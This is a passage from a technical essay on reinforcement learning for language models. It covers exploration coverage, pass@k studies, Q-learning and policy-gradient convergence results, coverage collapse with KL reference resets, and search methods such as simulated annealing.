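Here $Y_x^*$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ that earn the highest possible reward, and $\pi(Y_x^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces one of them. The fraction is the expected number of attempts until the first such response. $C_\pi$ averages this number over prompts, so a smaller $C_\pi$ is better.

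Coverage determines how many answers best-of-$N$ sampling needs (its use as a search method comes later). The method fails on a prompt only if all $N$ answers from the base model miss. If $p_x$ is the chance that one answer is optimal, then

$$(1-p_x)^N \le e^{-Np_x} \le \frac{1}{Np_x}$$

because $1-z \le e^{-z}$ for every $z$, and $e^{-z} \le 1/z$ for positive $z$. Averaging over prompts gives a failure rate of at most $C_{\pi_0}/N$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model. To keep failures below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to draw $N = C_{\pi_0}/\varepsilon$ answers per prompt.

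Suppose the base model solves half the questions 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. By exact calculation, it needs about 230 answers to reach a 5% failure rate, not the four that its average pass rate of 25.5% might suggest. Its coverage is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 100 = 51$, so the bound is 1,020 answers. The bound is loose, but it correctly reflects that the hard half determines how many answers are needed.

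A policy gradient samples from the policy as it changes, so good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee that training will find the reward if the update rule later destroys that coverage. Coverage is also an awkward summary, because a single question that the model can never solve makes it infinite.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, avoid this by looking at how the chance of success is distributed across prompts. They ask how many verdicts from the verifier, or reward queries, a policy gradient needs when the answer is a sequence of $N$ tokens (words or word-pieces) from a vocabulary of $k$. Their proofs rest on these assumptions:

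- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the verifier never makes a mistake.
- The model computes fixed features of the text, and training changes only the final linear layer that turns features into token probabilities.
- Some setting of that layer separates right from wrong. After any correct beginning, it gives the right next token a score at least $\gamma$ above every alternative. The number $\gamma$ is called the margin.

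Suppose the base model produces the correct response to a prompt with probability at least $\alpha$. A variant of REINFORCE can then raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ on average with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a target of 95% success, the bracket is 120 if $\alpha$ is 1% and just over a million if $\alpha$ is one in a million.

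The average error over all prompts depends on the worst ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the *likelihood quantile* $Q(\varepsilon)$ by ranking prompts by the base model's chance of success and taking the value a fraction $\varepsilon$ from the bottom. Reaching an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ queries rather than $1/\alpha$. If the base model has a 1% chance on nine tenths of the prompts and guesses blindly on the rest, training can bring the error down to about 10% with relatively few queries, but getting to 5% may take on the order of $k^N$ queries, as with the silent lock.

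A better update rule can't remove this barrier in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct problems on which every learner that sees only final rewards needs nearly as many queries as their method. They also show that better pretraining can't always help within this family of models. When there are too few labelled examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ directly, any pretraining method may leave $Q(\varepsilon)$ at $k^{-N}$.

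*Process rewards*, which score unfinished work, can make a correct response much easier to find. If the verifier can check after every token whether the response is still correct, the worst case falls from about $k^N/\gamma^2$ queries to about $Nk/\gamma^2$, plus the same $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ as before. The base model then needs a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token, rather than the whole correct response.

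In a synthetic test with 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, the base model's chance of success was below $10^{-12}$ on 4 of 32 kinds of prompt. After 4,000 updates on batches of 1,024 prompts, training with final rewards made no progress on those four, while training with process rewards raised the average success on them.

Real tasks are easier than this setting in some ways and harder in others. A mathematics problem usually has many valid solutions, which makes success more likely than the theory assumes. But having many solutions also makes an exact process reward harder to build, since a verifier that follows one reference solution will reject other valid ones. The exponential result is a worst case in which practice on solvable prompts doesn't help enough with the others. How much such practice helps language models has to be measured by experiment.

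### Does training add abilities?

The usual measure in these experiments is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with pass rate $p$, the expected value is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@$k$ is the ordinary pass rate when $k=1$, and with a large $k$ it measures how many problems the model can solve at least once in $k$ attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them when both were given more attempts. In mathematics, this happened once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights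 was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. In another training run, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

To see how this can happen, suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because 256 attempts at the second problem now usually fail.

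A success in hundreds of attempts could also be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where passing every test by luck is much less likely. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds no new reasoning patterns.

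Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They invented algebraic systems that pretraining could not have covered, used GRPO to train models only on single operations, and tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. The success rate on these chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The models came to reliably solve some problems on which they had previously had no observed successes. Some individual skills got worse as the average improved.

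Improvements on individual steps multiply across a chain. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes the chain in $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$ of attempts. Raising each step to 70% brings the chain to $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$. Practice on short problems, where reward is common, can therefore make long problems solvable even if training on the long problems alone would have produced almost no reward.

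Whether this is a new ability depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model never solves it in 128 attempts. But zero successes in 128 attempts rule out only pass rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A model that completes the five-step chain 0.24% of the time would show no success in 128 attempts about 73% of the time, yet it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. That model would probably lack the ability by Wang and colleagues' test but have it by the standard of Yue and colleagues, who sampled up to 1,024 answers. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples, $k$, needs a limit, since with an astronomically large $k$ even random tokens would include a correct solution.

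Results from longer training also challenge their conclusion. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained for much longer, periodically reset the reference policy of the KL penalty, and reported that the model came to solve problems its base model could not. More updates give rare successes more chances to occur and become more common. Cheng and colleagues also trained on problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, and larger groups increased the share of these that the model solved at least once in a few attempts. Both results are consistent with the rule that some attempt must first earn a reward, but they show that a model can learn to solve a problem even after its base model fails 128 times.

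In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a base model with 4 billion weights write solutions to 120 AIME problems. They replaced its next token with one from its reward-trained version whenever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. The pass rate rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, so these replacements recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%). Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

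This shows that the base model can carry out most of a good solution once another model makes the critical choices, but not that it would have made those choices itself. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own top choice at the same positions, the pass rate reached only 14.7%. They also sampled from a sharpened version of the base model, in which answers that were already likely become much more likely. This brought no consistent gain on AIME, but the test was imperfect because the sampler often ran into repetition or failed to finish. At 256 attempts, the mixture of models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which again suggests that training had removed some useful variety.

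The clearest increase in pass@256 comes from a method that uses a teacher model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher write solutions to problems near the limit of what the student could solve. They trained the student to imitate these solutions, then used GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reward-based training lowered it by 0.5. This shows that training can extend what the base model can solve, but the teacher's solutions contributed to the gain. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every $k$.

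The evidence fits fairly well with the view that reward-based training makes rewarded behaviour more reliable but cannot directly teach a step that the model never tries. On long tasks, the added reliability can take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding often. Most of the tests used models with at most 32 billion weights, so the size of these gains in the largest models is less certain.

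### Remedies and what they require

If too few attempts earn reward, a designer can change the starting policy, the tasks, the starting points or the feedback.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Solutions from people or a stronger model | The examples omit a necessary action |
| Easier tasks first | Tasks of graded difficulty that share skills | The skills don't carry over |
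| Partial solutions as starting points | Complete solutions, or states that can be saved and restored | The policy never learns the early steps |
| Step rewards | A reliable verifier for unfinished work | The policy exploits errors in it |
| Exploration bonuses | A useful measure of novelty | The policy seeks novelty that leads nowhere |

Demonstrations are the most direct remedy, and a few may be enough. Cai and colleagues selected only 20 problems per round for the teacher. But imitation can remove actions that training needs. Suppose a robot can lift certain objects only with a grip that the expert uses one time in twenty. There is about a 60% chance that ten demonstrations won't include that grip. If they don't, a policy that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. Reward-based training samples from that policy, so it never tries the grip.

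Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that, on some problems, a policy copied from too few demonstrations has at least an even chance of excluding every near-optimal policy, in which case no number of trials with it can find one. They propose spreading probability over more actions where demonstrations are scarce. This made later reward-based training more effective on simulated and real robots, without making the initial policy worse.

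Easier tasks work when they teach parts of the harder ones, as the single operations did for Wang and colleagues. They also protect what the model already knows. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on problems with no successes in 128 attempts caused substantial forgetting on easier ones. Replacing half of them with easier problems largely prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hard problems. Adding very easy problems didn't help and sometimes hurt.

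Starting the learner from a partial solution can make a distant reward reachable without changing the reward. If five of the silent lock's six dials are already set correctly, the learner needs about ten tries to find the last digit. It then starts with four dials set, and must find the fifth digit and repeat what it has learned about the sixth. Working backwards takes about 60 tries in total, as with the clicking dials, but someone must already know the combination. In mathematics, the model can start near the end of a worked solution, then from earlier points as it improves.

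Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, applied a related idea without needing a known solution. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Go-Explore kept an archive of the situations it had reached, returned to a promising one, and explored at random from there, adding new situations to the archive. It then trained a policy on the best routes, starting near the end and working backwards. Because the archive saved partial progress, the program didn't have to make every lucky move in a single attempt. This depended on a simulator that could restore earlier states, which is usually impossible with a physical robot or a live website.

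Step rewards require a verifier that can judge unfinished work, though not a solution in advance. The training update must also credit each reward to the step that earned it, because potential-based bonuses cancel out when the update uses only an answer's total reward.

An exploration bonus requires the least information of any method here, but it also provides the weakest guarantee. On the silent lock, a bonus for untried settings only prevents repetition, so finding the combination still takes half a million attempts on average. The bonus can help much more in a maze, where reaching a new room is usually progress. The common bonus for language models, an entropy bonus, rewards unpredictable output, which is a weak measure of progress. Cheng and colleagues found that combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty gave the best results on easy problems, where models became predictable too soon.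 On hard problems, the combination destabilised training, and removing both terms gave higher reward.

### A pass-rate test before training

A designer can estimate how often training will have something to learn from before making any update:

1. Draw about 200 questions at random from the training set.
2. Let the starting model answer each one 256 times, with the prompt, temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and verifier that training will use.
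3. Divide each question's answers at random into groups of the size that training will use, and count the groups that contain both a success and a failure.
4. Record each question's pass rate, since the average alone can mislead.
5. Read some rejected answers, especially for questions with no successes.

For groups of 16, the result might look like this:

| Pass rate | Share of questions | Useful groups |
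|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 1% | 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 97% |
| 95% | 10% | 56% |

About 30% of all groups would be useful, compared with 91% if every question had the average pass rate of 13.8%. Most of the signal here comes from the questions with a 20% pass rate, which make up a fifth of the total. The designer could give those questions a larger share of early training and add easier versions of the questions the model never solves.

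The length limit needs to leave room for answers to grow during training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, twice as many as the base model's, so a limit that suits the starting model may cut off the longer solutions that training would otherwise develop.

A row of zeros may have a simpler cause than difficulty. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a self-published handbook (Verma, 2026), recommends first checking the variation within groups, the code that extracts the answer and the reward for format. A curriculum won't help if the model writes correct answers that the code can't read.

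Even a question with a genuine zero, meaning no successes in 256 attempts, could have a pass rate of up to about 1.2%, and at that rate 17% of groups of 16 would still be useful. Zeros on all 200 questions are much stronger evidence, because the average pass rate is then very probably below 0.006% and fewer than one group in a thousand would be useful. At 32 questions per step, that is less than one useful group every 33 steps, so training needs one of the remedies before it starts.

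The test uses 51,200 answers, the same number as 100 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, or about 1% of that run. A smaller sample of 16 answers per question can identify questions of moderate difficulty, but it can't distinguish a pass rate of 1% from zero. Cai and colleagues repeated their measurement before each round, because questions that once gave no successes may have become useful, while others have become too easy to learn from.

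## Choosing an update rule that reaches the optimum

Once some attempts earn a reward, the update rule has to use them to improve the policy. For small problems, certain rules have been proved to converge to the best policy. Less has been proved for problems that more closely resemble language model training. Even a rule that raises the average reward at every step can take impractically long to reach the optimum.

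### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, in which the entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes $a$, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the program changes the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the target, and each update moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$, the step size, of the way towards it. Suppose a robot stands next to a goal worth 10, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and an entry that starts at 0. Three visits raise the entry to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The entry for the previous step now has a target of $0.99 \times 8.75 \approx 8.66$, so the goal's value spreads backwards through the table.

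Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its true value with probability 1 under three conditions:

1. *The agent tries every action in every state without end.* An action that it stops trying might lead to the best reward. Watkins and Dayan remark that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition.
2. *For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.* Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy this. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, and half of the initial error remains for ever. A constant step of 0.1 is too large in the long run: if the reward is 0 or 1 at random, the estimate keeps fluctuating by about 0.11 around the true average.
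3. *Rewards are bounded.* No single freak reward can then undo the averaging.

Because of the discount factor $\gamma$, repeated updates shrink the largest error in the table. If no entry is wrong by more than $e$, the average target is wrong by at most $\gamma e$, because its only error comes from the next state's estimate, which the rule multiplies by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cutting the largest error a hundredfold can take about 460 rounds through the whole table. Tsitsiklis gave another proof in 1994 that treats Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the general theory of noisy step-by-step averaging.

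The theorem requires a table, and most interesting problems are too big for one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token answers, so an agent couldn't try each one even once.

### How shared weights can make values diverge

Larger problems need *function approximation*, in which a formula or neural network computes all the values from a smaller set of shared weights. Because the weights are shared, changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

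A two-state example shows the danger. It is a simplified version of one that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996. The agent moves from the first state to the second, and then the episode ends. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The program estimates them as $w$ and $2w$, which would be exactly right at $w = 0$. Suppose it learns only from the first move, perhaps because another policy recorded the data and the recordings stop there. The target for the first state is $\gamma \cdot 2w$, so the update is

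$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = w\,[\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]$$

If $\gamma$ is above one half, the factor in brackets is greater than 1 and $w$ grows without bound. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is 1.08, and 100 updates turn $w = 1$ into about 2,200. Each update moves the first estimate towards its target but also moves the target nearly twice as far in the same direction.

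Divergence here needs three ingredients, which researchers call the *deadly triad*:

- function approximation;
- *bootstrapping*, which means using the program's own estimates as targets;
- *off-policy* learning, which means training on data that the policy under evaluation did not produce.

Removing any one of them repairs the example.

| Version ($\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.1$) | What happens |
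|---|---|
| All three ingredients | $w$ grows by 8% per update |
| A separate table entry for each state | The first estimate settles at 0.9 times the second |
| The actual return, 0, as the target | $w$ shrinks by 10% per update |
| Updates on both moves of every episode | $w$ shrinks by 35% per episode |

Random noise does not cause this failure. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) notes that such algorithms can fail even when every update equals its average. The failure doesn't require a neural network either, since $w$ and $2w$ are about the simplest approximation possible. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most research still used linear approximators for some time because they had better guarantees than neural networks. That changed after the success of DQN, a Q-learning system with a neural network that learned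 to play Atari games.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits DQN's stability to two additions. *Experience replay* trains the network on random samples of past moves, and a *target network* computes the targets from an older copy of the weights. A target network alone doesn't prevent divergence in the two-state example. While the old copy $w_0$ stays fixed, $w$ settles at $2\gamma w_0 = 1.8\,w_0$, so each refresh of the copy multiplies the estimate by 1.8 again. Adding a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ to the squared error changes the factor to $1.8/(1+\lambda)$, which is below 1 if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8.

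Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove that combining a modified target network with a penalty on large weights makes several otherwise divergent methods converge, including linear Q-learning. The learned values converge to the solution of the penalized problem, so they are somewhat biased when the true values aren't 0. No such guarantee exists for deep networks in general.

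*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that each ingredient is also a matter of degree. For example, using several real rewards before the first estimate weakens bootstrapping. GRPO does not bootstrap at all because it uses only the rewards of finished answers.

### A hill with flat stretches but no false peaks

Policy gradient methods change the policy's weights directly. Their theory usually assumes a *softmax* policy, which has one weight $\theta_a$ per response $a$ and chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$.

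A small slope doesn't guarantee that the expected reward is close to its maximum, because the expected reward may not be concave in the weights. Even in the toy problem with a single weight, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ is an S-shaped curve. Its slope $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001 both at $p = 0.999$, where training is almost finished, and at $p = 0.001$, where it has hardly begun. If the curve were concave, its slope could only decrease on the way to the maximum.

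The slope in the toy problem is also exactly $p$ times the remaining gap to the best reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a general version of this. If response $a^*$ is the only best one, then

$$\|\nabla J\| \ge \pi(a^*)\,(J^* - J)$$

An inequality of this kind is called *gradient domination*. It rules out false peaks, because the gradient can't be zero while there is a gap and the best response has nonzero probability. But if $\pi(a^*)$ is tiny, the gradient can be tiny too, even when the gap is large.

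The inequality also gives a convergence rate. A small step along the gradient raises $J$ by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, which is at least $\pi(a^*)^2$ times the squared gap. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own square falls like $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The gap is therefore at most of order $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the best response's lowest probability during training. Starting from equal probabilities for $K$ responses, Mei and colleagues get the explicit bound $5K^2/t$. With three responses, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 4,500 steps. They also prove that the gap can't shrink faster than $1/t$ in the long run.

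The constant $c$ greatly affects how many updates are needed. In one example, three responses earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, exact gradient steps come close to the optimum within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves to the second-best response and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

An entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a different policy from the one that maximizes reward. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and the same three rewards, that policy chooses the best response only 73% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest using the bonus first and then switching it off.

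### Exponential delays in long tasks

These results extend to problems with many states, provided that training starts from every state with some probability. The gap still shrinks like $1/t$, but the constant can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state in which reaching an average gap of 0.07 takes at least

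$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many moves ahead rewards still matter. Training has every advantage: exact gradients, equal initial probabilities for all actions, and starts spread evenly over all states.

The main states form a chain. The best move in one state pays off only after training has learned the best moves in states further along. Until then, training makes that move less likely, so a longer wait means a longer recovery. Li and colleagues show that each state needs at least roughly as many steps as the state two places before it in the order of learning, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later in that order take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps.

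The result shows that you can tell little about training time from a proof of convergence, though ordinary tasks are unlikely to look like this chain. The slow convergence also depends on the update rule. An ordinary gradient barely changes the weights of rare actions. The *natural policy gradient* corrects for this, and the number of steps it needs does not depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why PPO and a related method, TRPO, which build on that rule, work better in practice.

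### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can become exponentially slow even when training treats a whole answer as one action, which leaves no chain of states to cause the delay. This can happen even if the base model often finds the best response.

To see how, extend the toy problem to three responses. Suppose "10 cm" earns 1, "10" without the unit earns 0.9, and a wrong answer earns 0. The first two responses have one weight each, while the wrong answer's weight is fixed. At the start, their probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The expected reward is 0.467, and the gradient for each weight is

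$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,[\,r(a) - J\,]$$

This gives $\frac{1}{6} \times 0.533 \approx 0.089$ for "10 cm" and $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.433 \approx 0.144$ for "10". The second-best response gets the larger push because it is twice as common. That makes it more common still, which increases its next push. Following the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 gives approximately these results:

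| Steps | "10 cm" | "10" | Wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 0.47 |
| 1,200 | 2.0% | 96.6% | 1.3% | 0.89 |
| 18,000 | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 44,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% | 0.95 |
| 45,000 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

The reward never falls, but coverage (the expected number of attempts needed to get one best response) rises from 6 to about 240, and the reward stays near 0.9 for more than 40,000 steps. Once the wrong answers are nearly gone, only the 0.1 difference in reward between the other two responses can change the policy, and the best response is too rare for that difference to have much effect.

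The formal example is similar, with a target gap $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/64. The best response earns 1 and has a probability of 1/6, so coverage starts at 6. The runner-up earns $1-3\varepsilon$ and has a probability of 1/3. About $1/\varepsilon$ worthless responses share the remaining half, so each one's weight barely moves. Before the policy can settle within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, coverage must rise to a value that grows like $e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This happens with exact gradients and with any KL penalty to the base model.

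A fixed penalty fails because its weight must be small enough to keep the optimum's reward high, yet large enough to help responses that have become rare. In the toy problem, the weight can be at most about 0.035 if the penalised optimum is to earn at least 0.99. With a weight of 1, the optimum would earn only 0.67. But a small weight gives rare responses little help, because the bonus for a response grows only with the logarithm of how much rarer it has become than in the base model. When "10 cm" is 40 times rarer, a weight of 0.035 gives it a bonus of just $0.035 \times \ln 40 \approx 0.13$. That would shorten the plateau here, where the two rewards differ by 0.1. A stricter reward target requires a smaller weight, so a response has to become far rarer before the bonus is large enough to matter.

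The theorem's bound depends heavily on the target. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no penalty, it guarantees a delay of only 16 steps for a gap of 0.01, but $4 \times 10^{25}$ steps for a gap of 0.001. With a penalty, the bound is about 680 steps for a gap of 0.001 and 60 billion for 0.0001. A policy stuck on the runner-up in the formal example loses only $3\varepsilon$ of reward. The theorem is therefore about how long the last small improvement takes, which matters most when a small difference in reward corresponds to a large difference in what the designer wants.

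Whether this collapse can happen also depends on the kind of reward. If a verifier gives every response either 1 or 0, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability of a best response, so one can't fall while the other rises. Collapse can then happen only across prompts that share weights, when gains on some outweigh losses on others. Partial credit makes it possible on a single prompt. Because collapse occurs even in their simple example, Huang and colleagues expect it to persist in realistic training, though they don't prove this.

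### Resetting the reference policy

Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong but measure it from the latest policy instead of the base model. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Make the current policy $\pi_t$ the new reference.
2. Train on the reward minus a strong KL penalty to $\pi_t$ until the policy is close to the best one for that combined objective.
3. Repeat.

If training solves each round exactly, the next policy is the penalised optimum given earlier, with $\pi_t$ in place of the base model. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta\,r(x,y)}$, then rescales all the probabilities by a common factor. The multiplier depends on the response's reward but not on how common it is. The best response has the largest multiplier, so its share can only rise. In the toy problem, with a penalty weight of 1, "10 cm" goes from 16.7% to 26% after one round, 58% after ten and 90%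 after 29, when the expected reward reaches 0.99. With a strong penalty to a fixed base model, training would have stopped after the first round.

After $T$ exact rounds, the gap is at most $\log C_{\pi_0}/(\eta T)$, where $C_{\pi_0}$ is the base model's coverage. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the coverage, so a base model that finds the best response one time in 100 needs at most about two and a half times as many rounds as one that finds it one time in six.

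Real training solves each round only approximately, but Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same bound holds if the errors are small enough. For most prompts, the policy at every round also gives the best responses at least half the probability that the base model gave them. But the permitted error is only about $7 \times 10^{-7}$ in KL divergence for 29 rounds and a coverage of 6.

Their simulation suggests that reaching the optimum can be easier in practice. It had 102 possible responses, with rewards of 1 for the best, 0.8 for the runner-up and 0 for the others, and the best response started with a probability of 1/16. REINFORCE with a fixed reference needed 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520.

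The full guarantees cover the number of both gradient steps and sampled answers. They apply to simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models. For the PPO version, both numbers grow in proportion to the base model's coverage and to $1/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. PPO normally uses *clipping*, which limits how much the update counts an answer whose probability has changed since the program sampled it. In this theory, clipping reduces the number of samples needed but doesn't replace the penalty.

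Like the base-model barrier, these guarantees are proved for a softmax-linear policy, where the features are fixed and only a linear layer on top of them is trained. The reward must also be a linear function of the same features. Training a language model changes the features too, and the theory treats each answer as a single unit rather than a sequence of tokens.

DeepSeek-R1's training also reset its reference, but it used a penalty weight of 0.001, while the theorem for the PPO version requires a weight of at least 1 when the best reward is 1. R1's success is therefore not evidence for the theorem's guarantee. The theory gives a good reason to test resets when training stalls on partial credit, but it can't predict how much they will help a large model.

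### Finding the cause of a stalled or unstable run

A long reward plateau can mean that the policy is near the optimum, that the best responses have become rare, or that they were always rare. The reward curve looks the same in all three cases. One can tell them apart by sampling 256 answers to each prompt from both the base model and the current policy, then counting the answers with the highest reward.

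| Base model finds them | Current policy finds them | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | Coverage collapse | An earlier checkpoint, then a stronger penalty with resets |
| Rarely | Rarely | The base-model barrier | Demonstrations, easier tasks or step rewards |
| Rarely or often | Nearly always | The policy is near the optimum | Harder tasks, or stop |

At the lowest point of the toy run, 256 answers would contain about 43 best responses if they came from the base model and one if they came from the current policy. The count should be done separately for each prompt, as in the pass-rate test before training. If the current policy finds the best responses fairly often but no longer improves, a fixed penalty may be preventing further progress. If so, the gradients of the reward and the penalty, measured separately, will both be sizeable and point in opposite directions.

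Vanishing gradients are similarly ambiguous, since the slope is small at both ends of the S-shaped curve. With GRPO, you can tell which end the policy is at by comparing the share of groups with all right answers to the share with all wrong answers. In language models, entropy collapse and numerical mismatch between the sampling and training software can also stall or destabilise a run.

Diverging values are easier to recognise. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no true value can exceed 100, so an estimate of 500 must be wrong. The first test for the cause is to repeat part of the run with a step size ten times smaller. If the steps were too large, the estimates will settle. In the two-state example, the smaller step only slows the growth from 8% to 0.8% per update.

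If the values still grow, the next test is to freeze the policy and train the value estimates on fresh data from it. If the estimates now settle near the actual returns, off-policy data was probably the cause. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that on-policy learning improves the values and the policy together, so the two become consistent. When fresh data is impractical to collect, the alternatives are to use more real rewards before the first estimate or to add a penalty on large weights, and then to compare the estimates with actual returns again.

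## Using search on hard optimisation problems

A good update rule raises a policy's average reward. Many hard problems, however, require one excellent solution, such as a short delivery route, a fast program or a proof. For these problems, only the best attempt matters, and the policy can be discarded afterwards.

Suppose model A always writes programs that score 0.8, while model B's programs score 1.0 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The averages are 0.8 and 0.55, so training for expected reward favours A's behaviour. But someone who samples 50 programs from B and keeps the best gets 1.0 with probability $1-0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$. Variation between attempts helps in this kind of search, though it would be a nuisance in a deployed system.

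The pass@$k$ formula also gives the number of restarts a search needs. For a 95% chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts, when each succeeds 5% of the time,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

so 59 attempts are enough. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 299. This assumes that every attempt at the problem has the same chance, which an average success rate over many problems can't show.

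### Five search methods

To find the shortest route for a van that has to visit 30 addresses, a program using *random restarts* begins with a random route, tries swapping pairs of addresses and keeps any swap that shortens the route. When no swap helps, it saves the route and starts again from a new random one.

*Simulated annealing* also accepts some changes for the worse, which lets it leave a route that no single swap can improve:

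1. Start with any route and a high "temperature" $T$.
2. Propose a random change.
3. Accept it if the route gets shorter. If the route gets longer by $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
4. Lower $T$ slightly and repeat, remembering the best route so far.

When $T$ is 5 km, the program accepts a 5 km detour 37% of the time and a 20 km detour 2% of the time. After $T$ falls to 0.5 km, it accepts the 5 km detour about once in 22,000 proposals.

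*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of routes. It picks some of the better ones, changes them or combines parts of two, scores the results and puts the best back into the population. Most versions also keep some weaker but unusual candidates, because they may lead to new kinds of routes.

*Monte Carlo tree search* suits problems that a program solves one move at a time, such as a board game. It builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

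1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position to the edge of the tree.
2. Add a new position there.
3. Estimate its value, by playing on at random or with a neural network.
4. Update the averages of all the moves that led to it.

In a common version, the most promising move has the largest value of

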